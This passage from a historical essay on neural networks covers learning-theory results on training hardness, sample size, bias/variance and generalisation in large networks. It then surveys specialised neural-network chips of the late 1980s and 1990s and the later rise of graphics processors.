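|---|---|---|
| Sun 3 workstation to Cray X-MP | 200 times | About 4 |
| VAX to Alspector and Allen's planned chip | 1 million times | About 10 |
| IBM PC/AT to xAI's 100,000 Nvidia chips of 2025 | About 2 × 10¹⁵ times | About 25 |

A 100 × 100 grid has 10,000 inputs. Faster hardware could never have made back-propagation learn parity on it by this route.

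Hardware mattered a great deal for NETtalk, because the training was a fixed amount of work and a researcher who could afford a Cray had solved the problem. The answer to Minsky and Papert's doubts therefore depended on whether the tasks people cared about were more like parity or more like English spelling. Nobody could settle that by argument in 1988. The existing evidence, including NETtalk's quick learning, suggested that they were more like spelling, but it came from a few modest tasks.

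A method can also succeed even if the computation it needs grows rapidly with the size of the problem. Papert compared networks with "brute force" search programs, which he said scale just as badly. In chess, each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, so no computer will ever search the whole game. Deep Blue still beat Kasparov nine years later, because it only had to look far enough ahead to play better than he did.

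### Which doubts held up

The theorems are mathematics, so they all still stand. Minsky insisted in his online comment that back-propagation refutes none of them, because they are mostly about whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. The theorems don't rule out that other networks could avoid the difficulty, but in the same comment Minsky gave reasons for doubt that go beyond them. He thought that more layers help only "at an exponentially high price in complexity". He also thought that a network without loops could not decide connectedness unless it had about as many layers as the picture has points, though he acknowledged that he had no proof of this.

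A standard method for finding paths shows that this guess is wrong. One layer of units records which pairs of black points are neighbours. Later layers find which pairs have a path of at most two steps between them, then four, then eight, by checking whether some third point has a path to both. Fourteen rounds of doubling cover paths of up to 16,384 steps, longer than any path on a 100 × 100 grid. Each round takes two layers, and a few more read the picture and give the answer, so about 30 layers are enough, instead of 10,000.

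The network would be enormous, however. Each round has to check a trillion (10,000³) combinations of points. That number grows as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially, but the method is still very wasteful. The 1969 book describes a simple robot that can decide the question by moving around the grid while remembering only two positions. A program can also compute parity easily by reading the inputs in order and switching a single bit at each black point. Minsky and Papert were right that some tasks suit a step-by-step process far better than a single pass through a parallel network.

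Their broader predictions did much worse. Deeper networks proved fruitful, and Papert was wrong that networks scale very badly on the tasks that interested most people, including speech, pictures and text. The epilogue's argument for many specialised mechanisms has held up only a little better. The leading systems of the 2020s process text, images and sound with much the same kind of network, although they often use ordinary programs for exact calculations.

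Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher who first read the book in the late 1980s, wrote the foreword to its 2017 reissue. The publisher's description, reproduced on AbeBooks, quotes him as saying that the book's rigorous work "does not make the perceptron look very good". In *Foreword* (2017), his page about that text, Bottou asked what Minsky and Papert had understood that was missing from the research of the 1960s and 1980s, and is probably missing from more recent work too. He thought this a better question than whether the book killed research on perceptrons, which he called "the wrong question".

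In an earlier talk, *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015), he discussed how people build on the work of others. The talk's summary connects this theme with foundation models, which are large networks that one group trains and others adapt to many tasks. In 1988, programmers could reuse other people's programs, but anyone who trained a network usually had to start from random weights.

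## Did learning theory favour larger networks?

For most of the period, learning theory favoured small networks. Minsky and Papert had proved theorems only about networks with fixed detectors, and they relied on judgement and small examples when they discussed networks that train their hidden units. From 1987 other researchers proved that training even a tiny network of this kind could be impractically slow, and that a large one might need far more examples than anyone had. In 1996 Peter Bartlett of the Australian National University weakened the worry about examples by proving that a network of any size can generalise well if its weights are small. In more recent experiments, enlarging a network has often improved its answers on new examples.

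### Can a computer find the right weights?

In 1987 Stephen Judd, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts, posed training as the question of whether any choice of weights makes a given network answer every example in a given set correctly. He called this the loading problem and proved that it is NP-complete. The NP-complete problems are a large family that includes a version of the travelling-salesman problem. No known method solves every case of any of them in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

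Judd's proof used irregular networks in which the number of hidden units grew with the number of inputs, so simple networks might still have been easy to train. Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) that training is hard even for a network with only two hidden units and one output unit. The network can have any number of yes-or-no inputs, and each unit switches between two output values at a threshold.

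Their proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of items can be divided into two teams so that neither team contains a whole group from a given list of groups. Each item becomes an example labelled "no", with a 1 in that item's position and 0 everywhere else. Each group becomes an example labelled "yes", with a 1 in the position of every member and 0 everywhere else. The example with no 1s is also labelled "yes".

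Each hidden unit defines a plane through the space of inputs, and the two planes together must cut off all the "no" points and none of the "yes" points. The items whose points a plane cuts off form a team. A plane that cut off every member of a group would also cut off the group's point, which is a "yes". Suitable weights therefore exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the "no" points are 100, 010 and 001, and the "yes" points are 000, 110 and 011. One plane can cut off 010 and the other 100 and 001, so the network can fit all six examples. Blum and Rivest added six more points to rule out other ways of fitting the examples.

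Blum and Rivest's result concerns the worst case. If no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, every training method will become very slow on some training sets as the number of inputs grows. Blum and Rivest did not show that such training sets are common, or that they arise from speech or handwriting. They did expect methods that see one example at a time, such as back-propagation, to run slowly. But a researcher whose network learned its examples overnight could tell that those examples were not among the hard ones.

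Practical users also don't need a perfect fit, since a speech recogniser that makes a few errors is still useful. However, Judd had proved that the problem stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right, although his result was also about the worst case.

Blum and Rivest also found that a larger network can be easier to train. If the output unit computes the exclusive or of the two hidden units, the training problem can still be NP-complete. But a single unit can classify the same examples if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and a standard method finds its weights quickly. With 100 inputs, the number of weights rises from about 200 to about 5,000. They concluded that researchers should look for a suitable network and way of presenting the data, which the theorem does not rule out.

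The theorem assumes a fixed network because Judd had defined the problem that way. In Judd's *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning* (1988), the learner must store what it learns in one particular structure. Judd then searched for structures that made the problem easy, and *On the complexity of loading shallow neural networks* (1988) concentrated on networks of any width but limited depth. Judd's *Constant-Time Loading of Shallow 1-Dimensional Networks* (1991) reported a parallel method whose expected time did not grow with the size of certain shallow networks. These results favoured width over depth. *Loading Deep Networks Is Hard* (1994) took up the effect of depth, which Judd had left out.

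Blum and Rivest had left open whether networks of the smooth units that back-propagation uses are also hard to train. Hammer (1998), in *Training a Sigmoidal Network is Difficult*, proved that a three-unit network of sigmoids is, provided that the outputs must reach a certain accuracy and the output weights are restricted.

### How many examples does a large network need?

Even if a computer can find weights that fit the training examples, the network may do badly on new ones. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, calculated how many examples are enough to prevent this. They took a network of threshold units with W weights (counting thresholds) and N units (not counting inputs), and a target error rate ε on new examples. If the network gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its training examples right, it will almost certainly meet the target when the number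 of examples, m, satisfies:

m ≥ (32W ÷ ε) × ln(32N ÷ ε)

The argument rests on counting how many ways the network could label a set of examples. There are 2ᵐ ways to label m examples yes or no, but a network with N units and W weights can produce at most (Nem/W)ᵂ of them, where e is about 2.718. For example, a network with 99 inputs, 99 hidden units and one output unit has 100 units and 10,000 weights. A million examples have about 10³⁰¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and this network can produce at most about 10⁴⁴⁰⁰⁰ of them. If it fits the examples, it is very unlikely to have done so by luck.

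For this network and a target of 10% error, the bound comes to:

(32 × 10,000 ÷ 0.1) × ln(32 × 100 ÷ 0.1) = 3,200,000 × 10.4 ≈ 33 million examples

Baum and Haussler also proved a bound in the other direction. For the same network, any learning method that uses fewer than about 3,000 examples has at least a one in a hundred chance of missing the target on some problem, even though suitable weights exist. Between the two limits is their rule of thumb, which drops the constant and the logarithm:

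W ÷ ε = 10,000 ÷ 0.1 = 100,000 examples

Widrow had already recommended about ten examples per weight for 10% error, and Baum and Haussler thought this worked fairly well in practice. They called the constant 32 "undoubtably an overestimate" and expected the true value to be closer to 1.

Under the rule, a network with ten times as many weights would need ten times as many examples, and somebody usually had to label each one. Baum and Haussler saw a partial solution in training a large network and pushing most of its weights to zero. They proved that the number of examples needed then depends mainly on how many weights remain, and only logarithmically on the network's original size.

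Networks of the day had already worked with far fewer examples than the rule required. The sonar network, which had 744 connections and reached 90% accuracy, should have needed 7,440 examples but had 104. The larger NETtalk network, which got 77% of the sounds in the dictionary right, should have needed about 120,000 and had about 7,000.

These successes are consistent with the theorem, which holds for any problem and any method of choosing weights. A real problem such as English spelling is more regular than the worst case, and back-propagation does not choose arbitrarily among the weights that fit. Baum and Haussler's counting method could not take either fact into account.

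### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, made the fullest case of the period against relying on faster machines. They treated a network as one of the many statistical methods that estimate a relationship from examples without assuming its form. Suppose that many researchers each collect a training set of the same size and train the same kind of network on it. For a given input, their networks will give somewhat different answers. The average squared error of these answers, measured from the best possible answer, splits exactly into two parts:

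average error = bias + variance

bias = (average answer − best answer)²

variance = average of (each answer − average answer)²

If the best answer is 10 and three networks answer 7, 8 and 12, the average answer is 9. The bias is 1 and the variance is (4 + 1 + 9) ÷ 3 = 4.67. Their sum, 5.67, is also the average of the three squared errors, 9, 4 and 4.

A network with one hidden unit can compute only a few kinds of function, so it may make the same errors whatever examples it is trained on, which is called bias. A network with many hidden units can fit almost anything, including chance features of its training set, so it has high variance. More examples reduce the variance, but Geman and colleagues thought that difficult problems would need impossibly many.

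They tested this on 1,200 digits that 12 people had handwritten for AT&T Bell Laboratories. Each digit was a grid of 16 × 16 black or white points. The digits were neat, so they made the task harder by flipping the colour of each point with a probability of one in five. They set aside 600 digits for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the rest. For most network sizes, they trained 50 networks on different training sets.

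With four hidden units, the networks did best on new digits after about 100 training steps. Further training improved their fit to the training examples but made them worse on new ones, because variance rose faster than bias fell. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment for each size, bias generally fell and variance generally rose as the number of hidden units increased, up to 24. Even the best networks got roughly 40% of the noisy digits wrong. A much simpler method, which finds the most similar training examples and copies their labels, did about as well.

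In a further experiment, on clean digits, Geman and colleagues changed how the simple method judged similarity. Instead of counting the points at which two pictures differed, it measured how much one picture had to be distorted to match the other, ignoring simple shifts in position. Errors fell significantly, because the researchers had built in a fact about handwriting that the method would otherwise have had to learn. They compared this with children, who often remember a word after hearing it once or twice. In their view, brains could learn so quickly only because they started with the right structure.

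In 1992, Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat concluded that current feedforward networks were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception, "regardless of parallel-versus-serial hardware or other implementation issues". They accepted that networks suited some commercial tasks. A lender, for example, might have records of many thousands of past loans and only about 20 facts on each applicant, so there would be enough examples to learn from.

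### Did the argument hold?

The split into bias and variance is algebra, and it holds for any method of learning from examples. The idea that variance grows with the size of the network was an expectation that doesn't follow from the algebra, and in the digit experiment the variance dipped in the largest networks. Geman and colleagues noted the dip and suggested that it came from stopping the training early and from the complications of back-propagation. They had good reason to be cautious, since they had trained only 10 networks with 24 hidden units. But each of those networks had 6,418 weights and only 200 training examples, so the dip was also evidence against their explanation of why large networks fail.

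They next claimed that only a built-in model of the problem could control variance when examples were scarce. In their own experiments, however, stopping training early reduced the variance without telling the network anything about handwriting. Early stopping left more bias than longer training would have, because bias was still falling at the best stopping point, but it required much less insight than the "carefully designed biases" they thought essential.

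An experiment with 200 examples could not settle whether hard problems would always lack enough examples, because that depended on how much data people would collect. Martin and Pittman, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits Using Backpropagation Learning* (1991), had already reported error rates of 4–5% with a large training set and a large enough network. Geman and colleagues knew of that work but were thinking of the much harder task of reading any character that a person could read, on any material and in any light. They were right that nobody in 1992 had enough examples for that, but they did not foresee that networks would learn from vast collections of pictures and text that people had put online for other reasons.

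Hardware was the weakest part of the argument. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat wrote that "parallel architectures and fast hardware do not help here", because the difficulty was the size of the training set. That is true for a fixed training set, but when more examples are available, the speed of the computer limits how many of them a network can learn from. Passing Baum and Haussler's 33 million examples once through a network of 10,000 weights, without any learning, takes about 330 billion interconnects, or 15 days on a Sun 3 and less than two hours on a Cray.

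Computing time also limited the experiment. Geman and colleagues averaged over 100 training sets for the simpler methods but generally used 50 for back-propagation, because it took much more computation. With a faster machine, they could have tried networks with far more than 24 hidden units and found out whether variance kept falling.

Their advice to build in the right structure was good for the next two decades. The networks that read cheques in the 1990s applied the same weights at every position in the picture, much as Hinton's speech network had at every moment. Later experience suggests the advice matters most when examples are scarce. In 2020 Google researchers found that a network with much less built-in structure for pictures did worse than the usual kind when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat it when first trained on hundreds of millions.

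### Bartlett and the size of the weights

By the mid-1990s it was plain that real networks could learn from fewer examples than theory suggested. Bartlett wrote in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...* (1996) that the older bounds "seem loose", because networks often succeeded with far fewer examples than weights. He thought that counting labellings ignored a useful effect of back-propagation, which puts each training example on the correct side of a boundary and also pushes the output well away from it.

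Bartlett therefore counted a training example as clearly right only if the output was on the correct side by at least some margin γ. He proved that, with probability 1 − δ, a network trained on m examples satisfies:

error on new examples ≤ share of training examples not clearly right + √[(2/m) × (d × ln(50em/d) × log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ))]

Here d measures how complicated the network's functions can be when differences much smaller than γ don't count. For a network with one hidden layer, d depends on the size of the inputs, the margin, and A, the largest total weight any unit is allowed to receive, but not on the number of hidden units. Ignoring logarithms, d grows as A⁶, so doubling A multiplies d by 64.

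Small weights keep each sigmoid near the middle of its curve, where it is almost a straight line, so even a network with thousands of such units can compute only fairly simple functions. This gave a reason for two common practices of the time, penalizing large weights and stopping training before the weights, which usually start small, had grown too much. It may also explain why early stopping had helped on the digits.

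Bartlett's result removed an objection to large networks but did not show that they were better. His formula also gave poor numerical guarantees. If d is 100 and there are a million examples, the square-root term adds 29 percentage points to the error, and reducing that to 10 points takes about 11 million examples. The idea of a margin came from Vladimir Vapnik, who built support vector machines around it, so in the 1990s it also strengthened a rival of neural networks.

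### Why very large networks generalise

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 pictures, and it classified more than 85% of new pictures correctly. When they trained it again on the same pictures with random labels, it learned every label but did no better than chance on new pictures. The network could therefore fit essentially any labelling of its training set, so an argument like Baum and Haussler's gives no guarantee about its accuracy on new pictures. Limited capacity could not explain why it did well when trained on the real labels.

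Two years later Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that as a network grows, its errors on new examples first fall, then rise as Geman and colleagues had expected, and then fall again, often to a lower level than before, once the network is larger than it needs to be to fit its training examples exactly. The peak comes roughly where the number of weights equals the number of values the network has to fit. In one of their experiments, 4,000 digits with ten outputs each gave 40,000 values, and the peak was near 40,000 weights.

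By the same count, the 1992 experiment had 200 × 10 = 2,000 values to fit, about the number of weights in a network with seven or eight hidden units. The networks with 24 hidden units had three times that many weights, so the dip in their variance may have been an early sign of the second fall. Early stopping tends to flatten the peak, so this reading is plausible but not certain. In 2020 Zitong Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance in much larger networks and found that as the networks became wider, bias fell steadily while variance rose and then fell.

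Bartlett also worked on the new puzzle. In 2020 he and three colleagues proved that a simple linear method can fit noisy examples perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible when the data vary in a great many unimportant directions. The method can use those directions to fit the noise with little effect on its predictions. Bounds based on the size of the weights have done less well for deep networks. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found in 2019 that some of these bounds grow with the number of training examples, although the actual error falls.

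Another explanation measures a trained network by the length of its shortest description instead of its number of weights. If K bits are enough to describe the network, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new examples exceeds its error on m training examples by no more than:

√[(K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m]

Storing 10,000 weights at 32 bits each takes 320,000 bits. With a million examples and δ set at 1%, the formula allows an extra error of up to 33 percentage points. If the network can be compressed to 10,000 bits, the limit falls to 6 points, and it would be the same for a network with a billion weights that compressed to that length. Baum and Haussler had cited a 1987 version of this argument and described their own theory as a generalisation of it.

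In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain meaningful guarantees for language models, and found that larger models compressed better and had better guarantees. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of those colleagues, argued in 2025 that very large networks are less mysterious than people suppose. In his view, a flexible model generalises well if it also prefers simple solutions, and linear models can show the same second fall in error as neural networks. Such guarantees are still much looser than measured error rates, and researchers have not agreed on why ordinary training finds such compressible solutions.

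The largest language models avoid part of the puzzle because they have more examples than weights. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion words and pieces of words. That is about 38 examples for each of the model's 405 billion weights, nearly four times what Widrow's rule requires for 10% error. The comparison is loose, because neighbouring words are not independent examples and nobody can predict the next word with 90% accuracy. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia chips for the training.

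## What became of the hardware built for neural networks?

While theorists were warning against large networks, engineers were building machines to run them. From the late 1980s, Bell Labs, Intel and many smaller organisations made chips and computers for neural networks, some of them hundreds of times faster than a workstation, but none caught on. Their owners had much of the speed that Moravec and the DARPA panels thought the field lacked, so the history of these machines is a test of whether lack of speed was the main obstacle.

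### Why engineers expected to need special chips

Carver Mead, who designed the silicon retina at Caltech, recalled that in 1989 people assumed neural networks were programs for general-purpose computers (Mead, 2022). Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories did not assume this. Their paper *Neural Network Chips* (1988) said that the value of neural networks largely depended on whether parallel hardware could run them efficiently. Their *Hardware Implementations of Neural Network Models* (1989) said that for most applications simulated networks were "far too slow to be considered useful".

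In *Microelectronic Implementations of Connectionist Neural Networks* (1988), Mackie, Graf and colleagues at Bell Labs explained that ordinary processors were slow at running neural networks because they worked on two numbers at a time while the megabytes in memory sat idle. Since the weights of a trained network rarely change, they proposed placing many tiny processors throughout the memory, each doing one fixed operation on the weight beside it.

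The claim about "most applications" is hard to reconcile with the DARPA study, whose 77 applications nearly all fitted on cheap personal computers. The Bell Labs group was thinking about pictures and speech, where a network has to run many times for each page or second of sound. For that kind of work the arithmetic supported them. Dan Hammerstrom, who in 1986 had wanted to build a machine with a billion connections, gave the figures in the Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995). Fully connecting 100,000 units takes about 10 billion connections, and a good workstation of 1995 processed about 10 million a second. One pass would take 1,000 seconds, and a speech recogniser needs several passes every second.

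### Analog chips

Analog chips appealed to engineers because electricity does the sum by itself. If each input is a voltage and each weight is a resistor, the current through the resistor is the product of the two, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. Suppose that inputs of 1 volt and 2 volts reach a wire through resistors that pass 0.3 and 0.1 milliamps per volt:

1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 milliamps

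The current in the wire is the weighted sum. A digital multiplier needs a great many transistors to do the same job.

Lawrence Jackel's group at Bell Labs built a tiny 12 × 12 array of resistors in 1986. Yann LeCun, who joined the group two years later, recalled in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the group soon realized nobody could change the weights after manufacture. The amplifiers and converters around the edge also used up most of the space the small resistors had saved.

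The next chip had 54 units and 2,916 programmable connections, each of which could add current, remove it or do nothing. Mackie and colleagues attached it to a minicomputer to pick out features in handwritten digits. The chip sped up this step more than a thousandfold, and they reported that it allowed experiments that would have been too slow to simulate. LeCun recalled that the chip's speed depended on how fast numbers could get on and off it, a weakness that Mackie and colleagues did not stress. They had also designed a chip that held each weight as the difference in charge between two capacitors. The charge leaked away by about 1% every five minutes at room temperature.

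Intel announced its own analog chip, the ETANN, in 1989. It had 64 units and 10,240 weights, and stored each weight as charge trapped in a transistor, much as flash memory does, so the chip kept its weights without power. Intel claimed it could process about 2 billion connections a second. A personal computer calculated the changes to the weights and wrote them into the chip through a separate training device.

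WikiChip's *ETANN* repeats the view that Intel's ETANN chip was the first successful commercial neural processor. The Computer History Museum, which owns two of the chips, says neural networks were then close to a commercial dead end, and mentions one attempt to build a missile seeker around the ETANN. The columnist John Dvorak wrote that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* reports that he also told readers there was "something big lurking beneath the surface" of the technology.

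Bell Labs made the fastest analog chips. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) reported more than 100 billion connections a second from 256 units with 128 weights each. LeCun gives 320 billion for Net32k, which seems to be the same design. Each weight could only be −1, 0 or 1, but users could combine several units into one to get finer weights.

Its contemporary ANNA had 64 units with 64 weights each, accurate to 6 bits, and could process 4 billion connections a second. In a realistic test it ran a digit-reading network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, or 130 million connections a second, which is 3% of the chip's peak. Such gaps usually come from time spent moving numbers and from layers that don't fill the chip, though LeCun gives no breakdown. ANNA was still about 500 times faster than the best workstations of its day.

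### Digital machines

Hammerstrom's company, Adaptive Solutions, went for flexibility. Its CNAPS chip had 64 simple digital processors, which all carried out the same instruction at the same moment on different numbers. To run a layer of a network, the machine gives each processor one unit and broadcasts the inputs one at a time. Every processor multiplies the input by its own weight and adds the product to its running total. A machine with four chips had 256 processors running at 25 million steps a second:

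256 × 25,000,000 = 6.4 billion connections per second

The machine reached this speed only if every processor had a unit to work on. For a network with 256 inputs, 128 hidden units and 64 outputs, many processors sat idle, and Hammerstrom's method gives a speed of about 2.3 billion connections per second. He claimed that CNAPS would run this network about 600 times as fast as a workstation, but he counted 73,792 connections, and the layers he listed have only about 41,000. With the correct count, CNAPS would be about 370 times as fast.

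Hammerstrom also wrote that one chip could train all of NETtalk in about 7 seconds, but he did not say how many passes through the training data he assumed. At the chip's learning speed, the 50 passes of the original experiment would take about 15 seconds, compared with 10 to 26 hours on a Sun 3, so his figure is the right order of magnitude.

Memory was the main limitation. To keep 64 processors busy, the memory had to deliver 3.2 billion bytes a second, which in the early 1990s was practical only if it was on the same chip. That left each processor with 4 kilobytes. Training required 6 bytes per weight, so the four-chip machine could train a network of at most about 160,000 weights. The VAX in the DARPA panel's table was far slower but had room for 32 million.

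At the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, Nelson Morgan's speech group built the Ring Array Processor, which linked up to 40 ordinary signal-processing chips, each with at least 4 megabytes of memory. The group measured up to 574 million connections a second, and 106 million a second while learning. In 1995 it followed this with a board built around a processor of its own design, which could do 320 million multiply-and-adds a second.

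Other groups programmed existing parallel computers, and Atlas and Suzuki described two cases. In one, forty linked transputers, processors with their own memory and communication links, trained a network of 51,200 weights about 13 times as fast as one Sun 3. The speedup was smaller on smaller networks because the processors spent more time exchanging messages. In the other, Dean Pomerleau and colleagues first divided a network's units among the ten processors of Carnegie Mellon's Warp, but the processors' small memories limited the size of the network. They then kept the weights in a larger shared memory and divided the training examples instead, reaching 17 million connections a second while learning.

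### The machines and the DARPA forecast

The 1988 DARPA study forecast that hardware would reach 10¹² interconnects per second and store 10¹⁰ interconnects by about 1994. The speeds in the table are peak speeds, except the Ring Array Processor's, which was measured.

| Machine | Interconnects per second | How far short of 10¹² | Weights it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net32k | 320 billion | 3 times | 32,768, each −1, 0 or 1 |
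| CNAPS, four chips | 6.4 billion | 160 times | About 490,000 |
| ANNA | 4 billion | 250 times | 4,096 on the chip |
| ETANN | 2 billion | 500 times | 10,240 |
| Ring Array Processor, 40 processors | 574 million | 1,700 times | About 40 million |

Net32k came close to the forecast speed only because its multiplications were trivial. No machine came within a factor of 200 of the forecast for storage. Atlas and Suzuki's 1989 table included one design near 10¹² connections a second, a mesh of processors they had worked out themselves. Its speed while learning, 690 billion connections a second, was a projection from analysis. Optical machines, on which the study's forecast depended, remained experimental. Reetuparna Das of the University of Michigan mentions several that used holograms in a history for the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, but doesn't give their speeds.

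Intel and Nestor built a different kind of chip, the Ni1000, with military funding. It stored up to 1,024 example patterns and measured the distance from a new input to each one. Its makers claimed 16.5 billion operations a second, though the editor's note above their article gave 25 billion.

### Why they disappeared

Mackie and colleagues at Bell Labs predicted the main problem in 1988. They wrote that putting a method into custom silicon to gain speed "can only be done once", and that later gains would come from the same smaller transistors that everyone else was using. The makers of ordinary processors got those transistors first and had millions of customers to pay for each new design.

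The Sun 3 of 1988 ran at 250,000 interconnects a second and Hammerstrom's workstation of 1995 at 10 million, a fortyfold gain in seven years, or a doubling about every 16 months. Scott Fahlman had warned that a chip could take two or three years to build. With workstations improving at that rate, a chip designed to be 100 times faster than a workstation would be only about 27 times faster if it took two and a half years to build. ANNA's lead over workstations shrank from about 500 times to about 13 times by 1995, by Hammerstrom's figure. According to LeCun, reprogrammable logic chips could match ANNA's speed two years after it appeared.

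Low precision also kept most analog chips from being used for training. If weights range from −1 to 1, a 6-bit weight can take 64 values, about 0.03 apart. Back-propagation often needs to change a weight by 0.005 or less, and a chip that rounds to the nearest value would make no change. With 16 bits, the steps are about 0.00003. In Hammerstrom's simulations, 16-bit weights were enough for every classification problem his company tried. In the introduction to Atlas and Suzuki's survey, Robert Marks wrote that back-propagation needed accuracy that only digital machines could provide. An analog chip could therefore speed up a trained network, but researchers spent most of their waiting time on training.

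A chip also speeds up only part of a job. Hammerstrom explained this with Amdahl's law, a standard rule of computer design:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left on the main computer + share on the chip ÷ chip's advantage)

If a chip handles 80% of the work and does it 20 times as fast, the whole job runs 4.2 times as fast. If it handles 20% and does it 1,000 times as fast, the whole job runs only 1.25 times as fast. A program that reads cheques has to find the writing, separate the characters and clean up the image before any network runs, so a flexible chip of modest speed could easily beat a very fast one that did only one task. Net32k and ANNA were nearly used to read envelopes and cheques, but AT&T dropped them for software on standard signal-processing chips.

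Software caused trouble even on general-purpose machines. At Carnegie Mellon, Kung (1992) reported in *Communications Neural Net Processors* that late delivery and unstable hardware and system software had delayed a project to train networks on the iWarp, a commercial parallel computer with 64 processors. The project used learning methods that his colleagues had already developed, which were often ten times as fast as ordinary back-propagation and could give that speedup on a workstation too. One of them, Quickprop, learned exclusive or in about 19 passes instead of 250. It used the last two slopes for each weight to estimate where the error was lowest, then moved the weight directly to that point.

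The market was also small, since a network that judges loans from 20 facts about each applicant doesn't need a special chip. By 1995 Adaptive Solutions was also selling CNAPS to speed up Photoshop, the picture-editing program. Its other customers included Sharp, which used CNAPS to read Japanese characters, and a Navy laboratory working on missiles.

### What the builders concluded

In 1995 Hammerstrom, who was selling chips, wrote that his team had "no regrets about the major decisions" behind CNAPS, though he wanted faster clocks, wider data paths and more memory. He expected analog chips to survive mainly in simple products, because it was much easier to make one work in a laboratory than at every temperature and voltage customers might use. He also thought methods were still changing too quickly to build one permanently into a circuit. The designers of the Ni1000, who were also selling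 chips, wrote in the same issue that neural networks were entering "a time of hardware plenty", when people would no longer have to keep networks small. The abundance they and Hammerstrom described was mostly in speed.

Memory and data limited the owners of CNAPS more than speed did. The machine learned at about a billion connections a second, almost a thousand times as fast as a popular workstation of the early 1990s. Under Widrow's rule of ten examples per weight, the largest network that fitted in its memory would need 1.6 million training examples. CNAPS could go through all of them in a little over four minutes, but few groups outside speech and handwriting had anything like that many labelled examples.

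Joel Davis, who edited the issue for the Office of Naval Research, was more guarded than his contributors. He acknowledged that neural networks had not yet revolutionised computing and suggested the field was "probably only in early adolescence".

LeCun was harsher in 2019, writing that none of the dedicated machines had succeeded, partly because they were inflexible and partly because some were designed for kinds of network with no proven use. He concluded that exotic technology is hard to bring to market, that the performance of the whole system matters much more than raw speed, and that "specialized hardware does not enable new methods". The last claim is too strong for his own group's early chip, because Mackie and colleagues had reported experiments they could not have run without it. But in those experiments they picked out features in digits, and the method that lasted, LeCun's network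 with the same weights at every position, began as software.

### Graphics processors

The hardware that did succeed was developed for video games. A graphics processor calculates the colours of millions of points on a screen many times a second, doing nearly the same arithmetic for each, so its makers gave it many multipliers. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung in South Korea used a graphics card to run a network that found text in pictures, and reported a twentyfold gain in speed. They ran many inputs through the network together, so the card could compute all the weighted sums as one large matrix multiplication.

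A year later Dave Steinkraus, Patrice Simard and Ian Buck trained a small network on a graphics card about three times as fast as on an ordinary 3 GHz processor. Their reason for trying it was that dedicated hardware for machine learning usually failed because of its cost, short useful life and poor software, problems that builders of the 1990s would have recognised. The gain was much smaller than that of CNAPS, but people who played games were paying for a faster card every year or two, so further gains followed.

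Programming graphics cards was awkward at first, because programmers had to express the calculation as drawing operations and store the weights as if they were images. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a version of C, a common programming language. LeCun acknowledged that researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and the Swiss institute IDSIA, among others, ran networks of his type on graphics cards before 2012.

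In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, working in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, trained a network with 60 million weights to name the objects in 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which had sold for about $500 each. According to LeCun, the network cut the error rate in the field's main competition from 25% to 16%. He stresses that the group published its code, so that others could repeat the result and build on it. At its claimed learning speed, the four-chip CNAPS would have needed more than two years for the same training, and it could have held less than 1% of the weights.

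The two cards had a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10¹² interconnects a second. The DARPA study had expected that speed by about 1994, but it arrived in late 2010, when Nvidia began selling the card, and it came from a gaming card rather than a military programme. The two cards' combined memory was still about seven times too small for the study's 10¹⁰ weights.

Success with graphics cards then created the market that the chips of the 1990s had lacked, and companies went back to designing hardware for neural networks. One of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, on sale since late 2024, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ interconnects a second with 8-bit numbers, about 2,000 times the DARPA forecast, and has memory for well over 100 billion 8-bit weights. Das points out that MANTRA I, a Swiss machine of the 1990s, already had several features of today's chips, including adjustable precision and grids of processors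 that pass numbers to their neighbours. Low precision has returned even in training, where modern chips make it work by scaling the short numbers as they go and keeping the running totals in longer ones.

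## What happened when networks and data were made larger?

Owners of fast machines also needed to know whether a larger network or more examples would improve results enough to justify the extra computing. Most theorists expected a larger network to do worse unless the number of examples also grew. From 1989, several groups tested this on real tasks by changing the size of the network, the number of examples, or both, and counting the errors.

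### Reading zip codes

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, Yann LeCun, Boser and colleagues at Bell Labs (1989) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They used 7,291 of the 9,298 digits for training and the other 2,007 for testing. The network received each digit as a 16 × 16 greyscale image and had to learn everything else from the examples.

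The network had three hidden layers. The first contained 12 groups of 64 units, and each unit took input from a patch of 5 × 5 points. All the units in a group used the same 25 weights, so each group detected one feature, such as an edge, anywhere in the picture. This layer had 19,968 connections but only 1,068 different weights. The whole network had 64,660 connections and 9,760 weights.

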